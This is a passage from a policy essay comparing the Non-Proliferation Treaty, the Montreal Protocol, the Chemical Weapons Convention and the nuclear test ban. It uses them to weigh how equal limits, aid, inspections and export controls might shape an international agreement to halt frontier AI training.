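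Each superpower also has to worry that the other won't restrain its allies. If the United States stops its allies from building bombs while the Soviet Union lets its own build them, the United States bears the burden of enforcement and ends up with more nuclear-armed opponents. By acting together, the superpowers share the burden and avoid being exploited. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers became willing to cooperate after seeing how troublesome their allies could be once they had nuclear weapons. France had begun to pull away from NATO's military structure, and China had fallen out with the Soviet Union.

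To test the model, Coe and Vaynman examined the treaty negotiations and collected data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. They found support for the model's predictions and concluded that the regime had substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, by much more than earlier studies had found.

Historians have questioned the part about motives. In *Article Review Forum 68* (ed. Maddux, 2017), Leopoldo Nuti argues that France and China were not the main reason for the change. In his account, the Soviet Union could by then strike the United States directly, which made both governments anxious to avoid a war in Europe, and Moscow had always worried most about a nuclear-armed Germany. Nuti still describes the superpowers as colluding, but for different reasons.

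On this view, the cartel charge is largely correct, yet many members benefit from the cartel. A government that gives up the bomb wants to know that its neighbours will not get one, and the superpowers can make that more likely. Pakistan's refusal to join without India fits this view. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) adds that the superpowers could not simply force everyone else to give up the right to build a bomb, so the rules had to serve the basic interests of states without one. Many of these states were also protected by a superpower, and could do without their own weapons if they trusted it to defend them.

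Equal treatment therefore matters less for getting states to join than the cartel charge suggests. Non-nuclear members accepted a plainly unequal treaty because it offered them security and civilian technology, and because for most of them building a bomb was a poor alternative. But the arrangement depends on cooperation between the strongest states. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in Maddux's collection, asks whether a rising China would cooperate with the United States as the Soviet Union did. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a January 2026 brief, argues that growing competition among the United States, China and Russia is already eroding the regime.

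### Equal inspection together with equal limits

The nuclear powers have never accepted both the same limits as other states and inspections to verify them, so there has been no proper test of whether doing so would answer the cartel charge. President Johnson offered inspectors access to American civilian plants, but the treaty set no limit on American weapons for them to check. Article VI holds out the prospect that no state will have nuclear weapons, but it sets no deadline and provides no way to verify disarmament. Washington and Moscow later agreed to limit their arsenals and inspect each other, but they kept far more weapons than anyone else, and the agreements did not let other governments send inspectors.

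The 2010 review conference endorsed full equality of inspection in principle, calling in its final document for comprehensive safeguards and Additional Protocols in every state once all nuclear weapons had been eliminated. As in the American plan of 1946, equality would come only at the end of the process, and the nuclear powers would decide when to complete it.

We therefore cannot learn from the treaty's record how the objectors would respond if the leading states accepted the same limits and the same inspectors from the start. Limited, voluntary inspection left the main complaint in place, because most objectors were concerned about the weapons. The record also suggests that inspection and limits are hard to separate, since the IAEA had little reason to spend money inspecting the five nuclear powers when they faced no limit.

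## The Montreal Protocol: lighter duties for late developers

Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer in September 1987. It gave developing countries lighter duties, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave extra rights to countries that already had nuclear weapons. China and India still refused to join because they thought the duties were too heavy for countries that had done little of the damage. Both joined after the members rewrote the treaty in 1990 and promised them money and technology.

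The main chemicals at issue were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. These chemicals release chlorine and bromine high in the atmosphere, which destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The 1987 text required industrial countries to halve their CFC use from its 1986 level by the end of the 1990s. Governments report their own production and trade figures under the treaty, so inspection was hardly part of the dispute.

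### Why the same cut looked unfair

According to Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, the developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people in 1987 but used 88% of its CFCs. That is more than 20 times as much per person as in the developing countries. If every country had halved its use, the developed countries' share would still have been 88%, and countries where few homes had a refrigerator would have had to cut their use when it had barely begun.

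China and India argued that the rich countries had caused most of the damage and should pay for most of the repair, while poorer countries had to deal with poverty and disease first. Both had also just invested in the old technology. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. Substitutes would also cost more. Talbot's *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* compares a CFC refrigerant at $0.50 a pound in 1987 with a projected $3 for a replacement in 1994.

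Indian officials also feared that their country would come to depend on replacement chemicals it could not make. Western companies held the patents, and Pfluger recounts that many were reluctant to hand over the technology. Critics spoke of "green imperialism". These complaints were close to the cartel charge, because a treaty would oblige everyone to buy the replacements from the companies that had sold most of the harmful chemicals.

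The Chinese government was divided over whether to join. Zhao and Ortolano interviewed officials for *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* and found that the State Planning Commission had opposed joining because it thought China lacked the money and skills to switch from CFCs. The chemical ministry worried about imported substitutes and the closure of new plants. The ministry in charge of refrigerator factories wanted to join, because the treaty barred members from buying refrigerators made with CFCs from non-members. The ministries eventually agreed that China would stay out until the treaty contained definite promises of aid.

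### A ten-year delay was not enough

The 1987 negotiators had already made an exception for poorer countries. *Article 5*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme, let a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person delay each cut by ten years and increase its use up to that level in the meantime. India produced about 10,000 tons of CFCs in 1990, or roughly 12 grams per person, so it had room to grow about 25-fold.

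The exception had two weaknesses for late developers. It postponed the cost of switching without reducing it, since members promised only to "facilitate" aid and access to technology and named no sums. The cap was also well below what rich countries were using. At the members' meeting in London in June 1990, one developing country's delegate complained of being held to a level 70% below that of developed countries and said the country had had to turn investors away because of the quota, according to UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990).

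The treaty also put pressure on countries that stayed out by requiring members to stop trading in the chemicals with them. This worked on countries that needed to import CFCs. DeSombre (2000) points out in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that it was much weaker against China and India, which made their own and could have supplied a separate trading bloc. One estimate at the time was that the two countries would account for a third of the world's CFC consumption by 2008. They could undo much of what the treaty was meant to achieve, which gave them a strong bargaining position.

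### The London bargain

The London meeting made the limits stricter for everyone and the terms more generous for developing countries.

| | Industrial countries | Developing countries under 0.3 kg a head |
|---|---|---|
| CFC limit in the 1987 text | Half the 1986 level by 1998–99 | The same percentage cut ten years later, from a later baseline |
| CFC limit after London | Zero by 2000 | Zero by 2010 |
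| Before the cuts begin | No grace period | Use may grow to 0.3 kg a head |
| Who pays for the switch | They pay for their own, and for the Fund | The Fund pays the agreed extra costs |

At London, the parties replaced a partial cut with a limit of zero for every country, to be reached on two timetables. The new Multilateral Fund would cover "incremental costs", meaning what a factory or government spends on switching beyond what it would have spent anyway. Seven developing and seven other countries sit on its executive committee. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group, so the donors cannot outvote the recipients.

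The contribution table in UNEP's *Annex IV* adds up to $160 million for 1991 to 1993, a quarter of it from the United States. The Roanoke Times (1990), in a report from London, put the total at $240 million. The other $80 million appears to have depended on China and India joining, at about $40 million each. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, told the meeting that Britain would give at least $9 million, and $15 million if other major consumers joined. In June 1991, when China announced it would join, the members raised the fund to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. By November 1992, after India had also joined, the Los Angeles Times (1992) put the fund at $240 million.

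The amended treaty also linked the followers' duties to the leaders' payments. It states that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations will depend on whether the promised money and technology arrive. A country that cannot comply because the help was inadequate may notify the other members. They must consider the case at their next meeting and may not start non-compliance proceedings before then. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has nothing comparable for states that think the nuclear powers have neglected disarmament.

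Governments found it harder to promise technology than money. The London text requires members to take "every practicable step" to transfer the best substitutes on "fair and most favourable conditions", which is weaker than the guarantee India wanted. Chris Patten, the British minister who chaired the meeting, told Parliament that governments could not guarantee the transfer "because they do not own the technology" (Hansard, 1990). One developing country's delegate had pointed out that the same governments could write laws to stop exports of the harmful technology. The practical solution was to buy access, and the costs the Fund may pay include patents, designs and royalties. Developing countries later had a related dispute over export controls on chemicals, in connection with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

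### Did the objectors drop the complaint?

At the end of the London meeting, India's delegate said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries, that the new one met many of their concerns, and that she would recommend signing it. China's delegate also promised to recommend joining. China joined in June 1991 and India in 1992. The treaty now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations.

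Neither China nor India joined only because it now thought the treaty fair. Zhao and Ortolano call the Fund China's dominant incentive, and also cite export markets and a wish to look cooperative. Pfluger thinks India remained reluctant even after London, and joined because aid and continued trade were better than the alternatives. Still, much of the complaint had been about who should pay, so the aid addressed it and was not simply a bribe. Later arguments were mostly about how much to pay. In 1992 the United States and European governments disagreed over the next contribution to the Fund, and in 1999 Malaysia said it would have to delay its phase-out unless more money came.

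The rules did not protect the industrial countries' lead in the old chemicals. Those countries brought their deadline forward and stopped most CFC use by 1996, while China's use kept growing with its economy, so the gap closed and then reversed. By 1997 China accounted for 30% of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals and 34% of production.

The Protocol did help Western companies sell alternatives to the chemicals it restricted. DeSombre notes that much of the Multilateral Fund's money goes on equipment, chemicals and expertise from developed countries. *Patents and the Role of the Multilateral Fund* (Seidel and Ye, 2015) advised members to keep budgeting for licence fees, because patents were likely to cover many of the newest alternatives. India was right to suspect that someone would profit, although the Fund paid part of the cost.

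### What the lighter duties cost

The delay weakened the treaty's effect on the ozone layer. Talbot cites an estimate that the exception reduced the planned 50% cut in world CFC use to about 35%. If China, India, Brazil and Indonesia all joined and used their full allowance, yearly production would more than double.

The Protocol also gave developing countries a reason to expand production before their limits took effect. Higher use from 1995 to 1997 raised their later limits, and they could expect the Fund to pay for closing the extra plants. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon factory while it was building others. The executive committee refused such requests and stopped funding the conversion of plants built after August 1995. Smugglers also took CFCs from countries where production was still legal to countries that had banned it, and in some American ports this trade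 was worth more than any other smuggling except narcotics.

DeSombre wrote in 2000 that it was an open question whether the big developing producers would ever stop production, since their growing output let them demand more compensation. The doubt was reasonable, but China met its first binding limit, the 1999 freeze on CFCs. By 2015, according to Seidel and Ye, the treaty had phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* puts the Fund's grants so far at $4.5 billion across 144 developing countries.

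### Why the ozone bargain was easier

DeSombre shows that the prospect of international rules helped bring about the substitutes often credited for this success. DuPont, the largest American CFC maker, had stopped looking for most substitutes in the early 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when such rules seemed likely. Once companies expected a market, they found substitutes quickly, and by 1988 DuPont and others were announcing competitively priced ones for some uses. Countries could therefore give up CFCs without giving up refrigeration. A government that wants a more capable AI model for the capability itself has no comparable substitute.

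Industry also had reasons to support the rules. American companies expected strict laws at home and wanted foreign competitors to face them too. Those developing substitutes stood to gain customers abroad. An AI company that stopped training larger models would have no obvious substitute to sell.

CFCs also gave no country a military advantage, so the rich countries could cut theirs first and let China's grow for a decade. The United States had refused to go first in 1946 because it would have had to give up the bomb. The ozone treaty is a worse model for AI than for other environmental problems, and Pfluger concludes that it is a poor model even for those unless negotiators can find affordable payments and back them with a credible threat of trade sanctions.

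### Lighter limits for AI followers

The ozone dispute nevertheless shows that countries can object to identical duties themselves. Kelly (2004), in *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, a World Bank evaluation, describes the treaty as an early precedent for giving rich and poor countries different legal rules, on the principle that all share the responsibility but not equally. Someone who judges fairness by where each country starts would object to an AI freeze, however strictly it bound the United States.

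But looser AI limits for followers could defeat the purpose of a halt. Damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions from all countries, so large cuts in rich countries could make room for some growth in poor ones. People who want to halt frontier AI often worry about what a single very capable system could do, wherever it is trained, and American cuts cannot offset that danger. Chinese models trail by about seven months, so if limits on China started ten years later, it would probably take the lead within a year and continue to advance the frontier.

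This objection applies more to the delay than to the rest of the Montreal bargain. Under a common ceiling, leaders could still compensate followers or give them access to existing models. Technology transfer is more difficult. Under the ozone treaty, developing countries received technology that replaced the harmful kind, but the chips and training methods an AI follower would most want are the ones a halt must control. A country that received them could build a dangerous system sooner if it left the treaty.

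## The Chemical Weapons Convention: a ban and inspections that apply to all

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the same basic duties, unlike the Montreal Protocol, which developing countries joined on lighter terms. No member may have chemical weapons, not even the two countries that started with most of them, and the same inspectors visit every member. Of the historical precedents for an AI treaty, the convention comes closest to combining identical limits with identical inspections.

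The treaty took effect on 29 April 1997, four years after 130 countries signed it in Paris, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). It now has 193 members. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for student delegates, lists the four countries outside it: Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan, and Israel, which signed but never ratified it.

### A ban that spares the chemical industry

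The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections. Article I of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* sets the same limit of zero for every member: never to develop, make, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any it has. Governments cannot opt out of parts of the treaty when they join, because it forbids reservations to its articles.

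The Convention counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas, and has it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War, but factories also use it to make plastics. The treaty allows a factory to keep tonnes of phosgene for that use but bans any army from putting it in shells.

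Members could therefore give up the weapons and keep their chemical industries. An AI halt would require members to give up more, since the training run that produces a dangerous model may also produce a very useful one, and inspectors could not tell the two apart by looking at quantities.

### Declaration and destruction

A new member has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons it has, including their location and quantity, and any factory that has made them since 1946. It also submits a plan for destroying them. Inspectors then check the declaration against the stock. After that, the government may move the weapons only to a destruction plant, where inspectors and their instruments monitor the work. The treaty's original members had ten years to finish.

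At American depots, the OPCW's inspectors had to confirm that the United States was destroying its entire declared stock of chemical weapons. The IAEA has no comparable limit to check in the nuclear-weapon states.

The United States and Russia both missed their deadlines. Koplow (2013), a legal scholar, describes Moscow as plainly unable to keep to the timetable despite substantial foreign funding, and notes that the stocks of India, Libya and South Korea, among others, were tiny by comparison. The United States finished last, on 7 July 2023, when workers at the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky destroyed its final munition more than 16 years after the original deadline. OPCW (2023) confirmed that this was the last weapon in any member's declared stockpile, and put the worldwide total destroyed since 1997 at 72,304 tonnes.

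The leaders thus gave up far more than anyone else, although the United States still had some weapons for years after smaller possessors had none. The gap in declared weapons has now closed. Some of the gap in know-how presumably remains, but it may not matter much. When the United States proposed a ban in 1984, it acknowledged that many countries could make such weapons and hide them.

### Routine and challenge inspections

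Most of the OPCW's work in industry is routine inspection. The treaty sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 contains those with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin, and members may make them only in small amounts. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, and Schedule 3 includes chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. Companies report what they produce, and inspectors visit to check. The OPCW chooses at random which of the lowest-risk plants to inspect, and the United States does not have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

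Routine inspections cover only declared sites. Under *Article IX*, any member that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection, which sends inspectors "anywhere without delay" in another member's territory. The inspected state gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The inspected state must provide access, but it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by proposing another way to show that a building complies with the treaty.

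No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reported that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty and that Cuba had accused the United States of breaking it at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser had asked for inspectors. The considerations he lists include the risk of exposing intelligence sources and the fear that the accused state would demand an inspection in return.

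The problem remained in 2018, when a gas attack killed about 43 people in Douma, Syria, which had joined the treaty five years earlier. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, attributes the attack to government helicopters and, in the subtitle, still describes a challenge inspection as "uncharted territory". The OPCW can investigate alleged use by other means, but nobody knows how well a challenge inspection, its strongest power against hidden stocks, would work.

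Britain held practice challenge inspections at its own government sites, and one lesson recorded at Tucker's workshop was that no building is too sensitive for some form of access. This is encouraging for anyone who wants inspectors in AI laboratories, but the British officials were testing their own arrangements and did not face a hostile government looking for secrets.

### How the United States narrowed its own duty

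The United States had originally asked for very intrusive inspection. On 18 April 1984 Vice-President George Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva with an "open invitation" to inspect, at short notice, all military sites and any other site that a government owned or controlled. The Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984) shows that he expected Soviet objections. He said that all governments had secrets, and that the United States was also willing to accept the burdens of openness.

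The equal-sounding offer would have opened all Soviet chemical works to inspectors but not most American ones, because the Soviet state owned its whole chemical industry while private companies owned most of America's. The Soviet news agency Tass pointed this out within days, as the New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *U.S. plan magnifies checks* (1984). NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets dash U.S. chemical ban hopes* reports that the Soviet negotiator Viktor Issraelyan called the draft a setback, especially on verification. Moscow had other reasons to dislike inspectors, but Tass was right about the effect of the wording. A rule for government data centres would create a similar problem today, because private companies own America's leading AI laboratories.

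The two sides' positions then moved closer. In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister accepted mandatory challenge inspections with no right of refusal, according to FAS. The Americans became more cautious. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a brief against ratification, criticizes Washington for dropping its demand for "any time, anywhere" inspections and says this helped speed up the talks. The final text covers private sites as well as public ones, which removed the imbalance Tass had complained about, but it lets the inspected state limit what inspectors see.

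Washington made another concession at about the same time. It had wanted to keep some chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation until other countries gave up theirs. According to the Heritage Foundation, Bush, by then president, agreed to a complete ban even if some countries kept their arsenals. Washington had made no such concession over atomic bombs in 1946.

In October 1998, Congress passed a law to carry out the treaty at home. The law, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, differs from the treaty on several points and takes back part of what the negotiators had agreed.

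| | The treaty | American law |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing an inspection | Only a three-quarters vote of the Council can stop a challenge inspection | The president may refuse any inspection that may threaten national security |
| Samples | Inspectors may send them to outside laboratories that the OPCW has approved | No sample may leave the United States for analysis |
| When a site's owner objects | The state must provide access | For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause |

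The warrant rule is the easiest to defend, since the treaty allows for constitutional limits on searches. The presidential veto is much harder to reconcile with the treaty, because it lets the suspected country decide whether to allow an inspection. The treaty also requires at least two approved laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the site, and the American ban on exporting samples means those laboratories would have to be in the United States.

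The U.S. *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* also protects business secrets. If a foreign government knowingly helps an inspector leak an American company's confidential information in certain cases, the president must generally impose sanctions on that country for at least five years. Congress was worried about commercial secrets in an ordinary, fairly mature industry. AI companies have more to lose from a leak, because stolen model weights would give a competitor most of what the developer spent years building.

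American supporters of the treaty feared that other countries would follow this example. The Congressional Research Service (2002) records their view that blocking a challenge inspection would violate a basic premise of the treaty, and that the treaty would be less effective if other countries copied the American provisions. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* predicted that other countries would use the same loopholes to refuse inspections that the United States had requested.

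Other members did not leave the convention over the American law that lets the president refuse challenge inspections. But nobody has requested such an inspection, so no president has had to refuse one. The episode is therefore better evidence of how fragile equal inspection can be than of how members react to a refusal. In January 2002, when the American law was already in place, an American official, John Bolton, told the Conference on Disarmament that challenge inspections benefited every member, and criticised governments that portrayed them as an abuse of political power.

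### The complaint about export controls

The objection that remained after the ban was about trade. During the Iran–Iraq war, a United Nations investigation into chemical attacks found that ingredients and equipment had come from several Western countries. Fifteen governments responded in 1985 by forming the Australia Group, an informal club that coordinates export controls on chemicals, germs and the equipment for turning them into weapons. According to *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025), members agree on common lists of goods to control, tell each other in confidence which exports they have refused, and try not to approve exports that another member has refused. Each government still makes its own licensing decisions.

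Many expected the group to close once the convention was in force, according to IDSA (2011), an Indian defence institute, but it continued. Its members could still refuse to sell chemicals to countries outside the group that had given up chemical weapons and admitted inspectors. Critics of these controls included India, Pakistan, China and Iran, which had been the victim of the attacks that led to the group's creation.

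The legal dispute was about Article XI, which bars treaty members from maintaining restrictions among themselves that would hold back peaceful trade in chemicals and are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention". Non-aligned states argued that this ruled out the group's controls on other treaty members. The group's members replied that the controls were compatible with the treaty and helped to enforce it. Article I gives them some support, since it forbids helping anyone, in any way, to make chemical weapons. The group's secretariat also argues, in the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*, that the group's work does not hinder legitimate trade and creates the trust that makes that trade possible.

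Both sides had a reasonable case. Douma suggests that membership of the treaty does not prove a country harmless, so some control over ingredients makes sense. But the group chose its own members and discussed suspect countries in private, and Brockmann reports that it had to counter an image as secret, exclusive and "cartel-like". The critics could also point out that the treaty already let members test their suspicions by requesting a challenge inspection. The United States accused Iran for years without requesting one, and Iran had no comparable way to clear its name with the exporters.

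The dispute eased in the early 2000s. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, more governments saw export controls as protection against terrorists, and in 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to have them. Most countries that have introduced controls since then use some version of the Australia Group's lists. The group also began to publish more about its work.

### India joins the club

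India changed its position the most. Its diplomats have praised the convention as non-discriminatory, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a ban on nuclear tests, both of which India rejected. India declared a stockpile of chemical weapons when the convention took effect and had destroyed it by 2009.

India then sought to join the group it had criticised. IDSA notes that chemicals were the largest category of Indian exports with both civilian and military uses, so India had much to gain from being a trusted supplier. President Obama backed its candidacy, France followed, and a team from the group visited in April 2011. India joined in 2018.

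That removed a leading critic but left the controls in place. The group has admitted only India and Mexico since 2007, and in June 2026 its members were 42 countries and the European Union (Australia Group, 2026), so most countries remain outside it. Countries can promise to follow the group's rules without joining, but only Kazakhstan has done so, and Brockmann suggests that others may see this as second-class membership.

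China has since revived the complaint in a broader form, through UN General Assembly resolutions in 2021, 2022 and 2024 on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology. Many governments understood these as criticism of all the export-control groups, including those for nuclear and missile technology. The General Assembly adopted all three, although every Australia Group member voted against them or abstained. India abstained each time, and Kazakhstan voted in favour. Brockmann attributes the wide support partly to older grievances over sanctions and refused licences, and also sees the debate as a symptom of the rivalry between China and the United States. The charge is now about technology rather than weapons, so the United States could expect much the same complaint if it accepted the same AI limits as China but kept its export controls on chips.

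### Equality or low military value

The convention removed the gap in declared weapons, and few members now describe the ban itself as a cartel. It is harder to tell how much of this success came from equal treatment, because chemical weapons were also becoming less useful to the countries that had most of them. In 2023 an American government editorial published by VOA called the stockpile the United States had just destroyed "obsolete".

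That description may exaggerate how easy the decision was, since a type of weapon can still be useful when the existing stockpile is obsolete. In 1984 Bush had told the Geneva conference that the United States was preparing to make modern chemical weapons if it could not get a comprehensive ban. By the early 1990s, however, the Cold War was over, and Washington and Moscow could give up chemical weapons and still have thousands of nuclear ones. A ban even helped them by taking away a relatively cheap weapon that weaker countries might use against them.

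The low military value of chemical weapons probably explains why the leading states agreed to a ban that included them. It does not explain as well why so many other states accepted the treaty without the complaints they made about nuclear weapons. Equality very likely mattered to them, since no group of countries could keep what the rest gave up. India's record fits this explanation but cannot prove it, because India also had stronger security reasons to want nuclear weapons than chemical ones and might have rejected even an equal nuclear ban.

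Some countries stayed out of the convention, which suggests that equality in one kind of weapon may not be enough. Egypt has long linked its refusal to join to Israel's nuclear weapons. A ban that left both countries with no chemical weapons would still leave Israel with a nuclear arsenal, and in Egypt's view could make the overall imbalance worse. China could reason similarly about an AI treaty that set equal limits on training runs but left the United States with far more chips. An AI treaty would also require the American government to give up something it considers extremely valuable, unlike the old nerve gas it burned.

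## Bans on nuclear tests and bomb material: equal rules that leave past gains in place

The Chemical Weapons Convention made its leading members destroy the weapons they had. Two nuclear measures from the same period require much less. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every member to explode a nuclear device, and a long-proposed "cut-off" treaty would forbid every member to make more uranium or plutonium for bombs. Under both, states would keep what they learned from earlier tests and the bomb material they already have. India refused the test ban largely for that reason. Pakistan has since blocked talks on the cut-off treaty, making a similar complaint about India's lead.

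### The same sensors for everyone

The test ban has no separate category for nuclear powers. Its members promise not to carry out any nuclear explosion, for weapons or any other purpose. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball, the five recognised nuclear powers all take this to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction.

The monitoring is just as even-handed. CTBTO (2026), a factsheet from the Vienna organisation that is preparing for the treaty to take effect, describes a planned network of 337 facilities, more than 90% of which already work. Seismic stations measure shock waves in the ground, while other stations detect sound waves in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air. A fourth kind samples the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. Every government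 that has signed the treaty receives the raw data and the analysis, with a first report within hours of a suspicious event. A country with no satellites gets the same readings as the United States, although Washington can add findings from its intelligence agencies.

Sensors cannot always establish what happened, so the treaty also provides for on-site inspection. Any member could ask for a team to search the area of a suspected test, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council would have to approve. Challenge inspections are easier to start under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires no vote in favour. Negotiators of the test ban made concessions on inspection in July 1996, partly to satisfy China (Mistry, 1998, *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*). No inspection has taken place under the treaty, because inspections can begin only when it enters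 into force, and it still has not.

### What a thousand tests are worth

When the treaty opened for signature in September 1996, the United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, over half of the world's total. China had carried out 45 and India one, in 1974.

The results of those tests remain useful after testing stops. Warhead designers use computer models to predict how plutonium will behave when explosives crush it and how much energy the chain reaction will then release. The models contain many quantities that theory alone does not determine, so designers run them on past explosions and compare the results with the records. A laboratory with records of a thousand tests of many designs can find out where its model goes wrong. With only one test, a designer can adjust the model to match the result but still have little idea whether it would be right about a different bomb.

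Subcritical experiments provide new measurements. Chemical explosives compress a piece of plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, so the treaty allows these experiments. Scientists can learn, for example, how plutonium behaves as it ages, and use the results in their models. Some states also have lasers powerful enough to ignite tiny amounts of fusion fuel. India could build such facilities too, but it would have far fewer past explosions to check the results against.

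How much a state loses from a test ban therefore depends on its past testing and the weapons it wants. Mistry points out that a crude first-generation bomb, of the type used on Hiroshima, does not strictly need a test, so the ban hardly affects a country that wants nothing more. A country with long test records and good laboratories can also manage without new tests. The ban is hardest on a state that wants more advanced weapons and has not yet tested them, which was India's position in 1996.

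American officials knew that they were giving up little. The United States at first wanted to keep the right to conduct very small tests. President Clinton dropped this demand in August 1995, after a group of government science advisers reported that tests below one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) would do little to keep the arsenal reliable. American supporters of the treaty still argue from the same asymmetry. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2025) recommends the treaty partly because advanced states can maintain their arsenals without testing, while less advanced ones would struggle to build an entirely new weapon. An Indian diplomat could have used the same point to argue against joining.

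China and France finished their testing programmes in the last months before the ban. China tested in May 1995, days after the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to extend it indefinitely, and three more times before the end of July 1996. France carried out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996. Japan called the tests a betrayal of the non-nuclear states and cut its aid to China, and Australia imposed trade sanctions on France. Both countries then stopped testing, with newer data than they would have had if the freeze had come a year earlier.

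The test ban did constrain the leading nuclear states. John Holum, who ran the American arms control agency, said that maintaining existing designs was a long way from developing new ones with confidence. He listed projects that the treaty would end or severely limit, such as an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Events since then have partly borne him out. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that the W93, which the United States plans to start producing in the mid-2030s, will be the first new American warhead design in service since the end of the Cold War. The ban and the American moratorium before it therefore coincided with a gap of more than 40 years between new designs. But the United States now intends to field the W93 without testing it, and no country with India's test record could field a new design that way with the same confidence.

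### Ghose's objection to a permanent freeze

India had a good claim to have first proposed a test ban. Its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing in 1954, and India supported the test-ban negotiations when they opened in January 1994. Its position hardened after May 1995, when the indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the five nuclear powers a permanent special status and set no date for disarmament.

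Arundhati Ghose, India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, made the argument most clearly in a February 1996 speech (*Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Plenary Meeting*, 1996). She said that a truly comprehensive ban would "freeze the nuclear status of all countries", and that a freeze with no end would let some countries threaten others with nuclear weapons forever. She called a promise to disarm with no set date "an unsigned promissory note", but she could accept a freeze for a short, fixed period that led to the elimination of all nuclear weapons.

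India thus wanted the freeze to be a step towards all states giving up their nuclear weapons. In August Ghose said that India did not insist on a specific timetable, only on a commitment in the body of the treaty to start disarmament negotiations. Many other non-aligned countries wanted something similar, and in June thirteen of them proposed stronger wording on disarmament for the preamble, where it would have had little legal force. Britain, France and the United States rejected even that. Holum thought that tying the test ban to a disarmament timetable would probably result in neither.

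India also demanded that the ban cover laboratories as well as test sites. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1996), Ghose lists subcritical tests, laser ignition and computer simulation based on "extensive data relating to previous explosive testing" as ways to develop a new generation of weapons. She says a comprehensive treaty "should have fossilized the technology of nuclear weapons."

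This would have been a fairer freeze, but very hard to inspect. Seismometers can detect an explosion from the other side of the world, whereas a simulation looks like any other work on a large computer. Mistry judges that even intrusive inspection could not reliably detect laboratory tests. India had asked in 1993 for a treaty that inspectors could verify, but by 1996 it was prepared to accept weaker verification in exchange for a wider ban. The states with the best laboratories could have evaded such a ban most easily, so it might have left India worse off.

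### India says no, and the rest sign

Ghose announced the refusal on 20 June 1996. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *CD/PV.740*, she complained that recent tests had given the nuclear powers data for simulations that would preserve their abilities "into the distant future". She also raised an objection that India had not previously made to the treaty. Countries around India were continuing their weapons programmes, she said, and India could not accept limits on its own capability while others refused to eliminate theirs.

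Eight days later, a new clause in the chairman's draft made matters worse by requiring 44 named states with nuclear reactors, including India, to ratify the treaty before it could enter into force. Indian officials saw this as an attempt to force their country into a treaty it had just rejected, and feared that sanctions might follow. In practice, the clause let India or any of the other 43 states block the treaty.

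The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so in August India was able to block it from sending the text to New York. Australia then took the same text directly to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to three. Only Bhutan and Libya voted with India. Ghose told the Assembly that India would "never sign this unequal Treaty, not now, not later."

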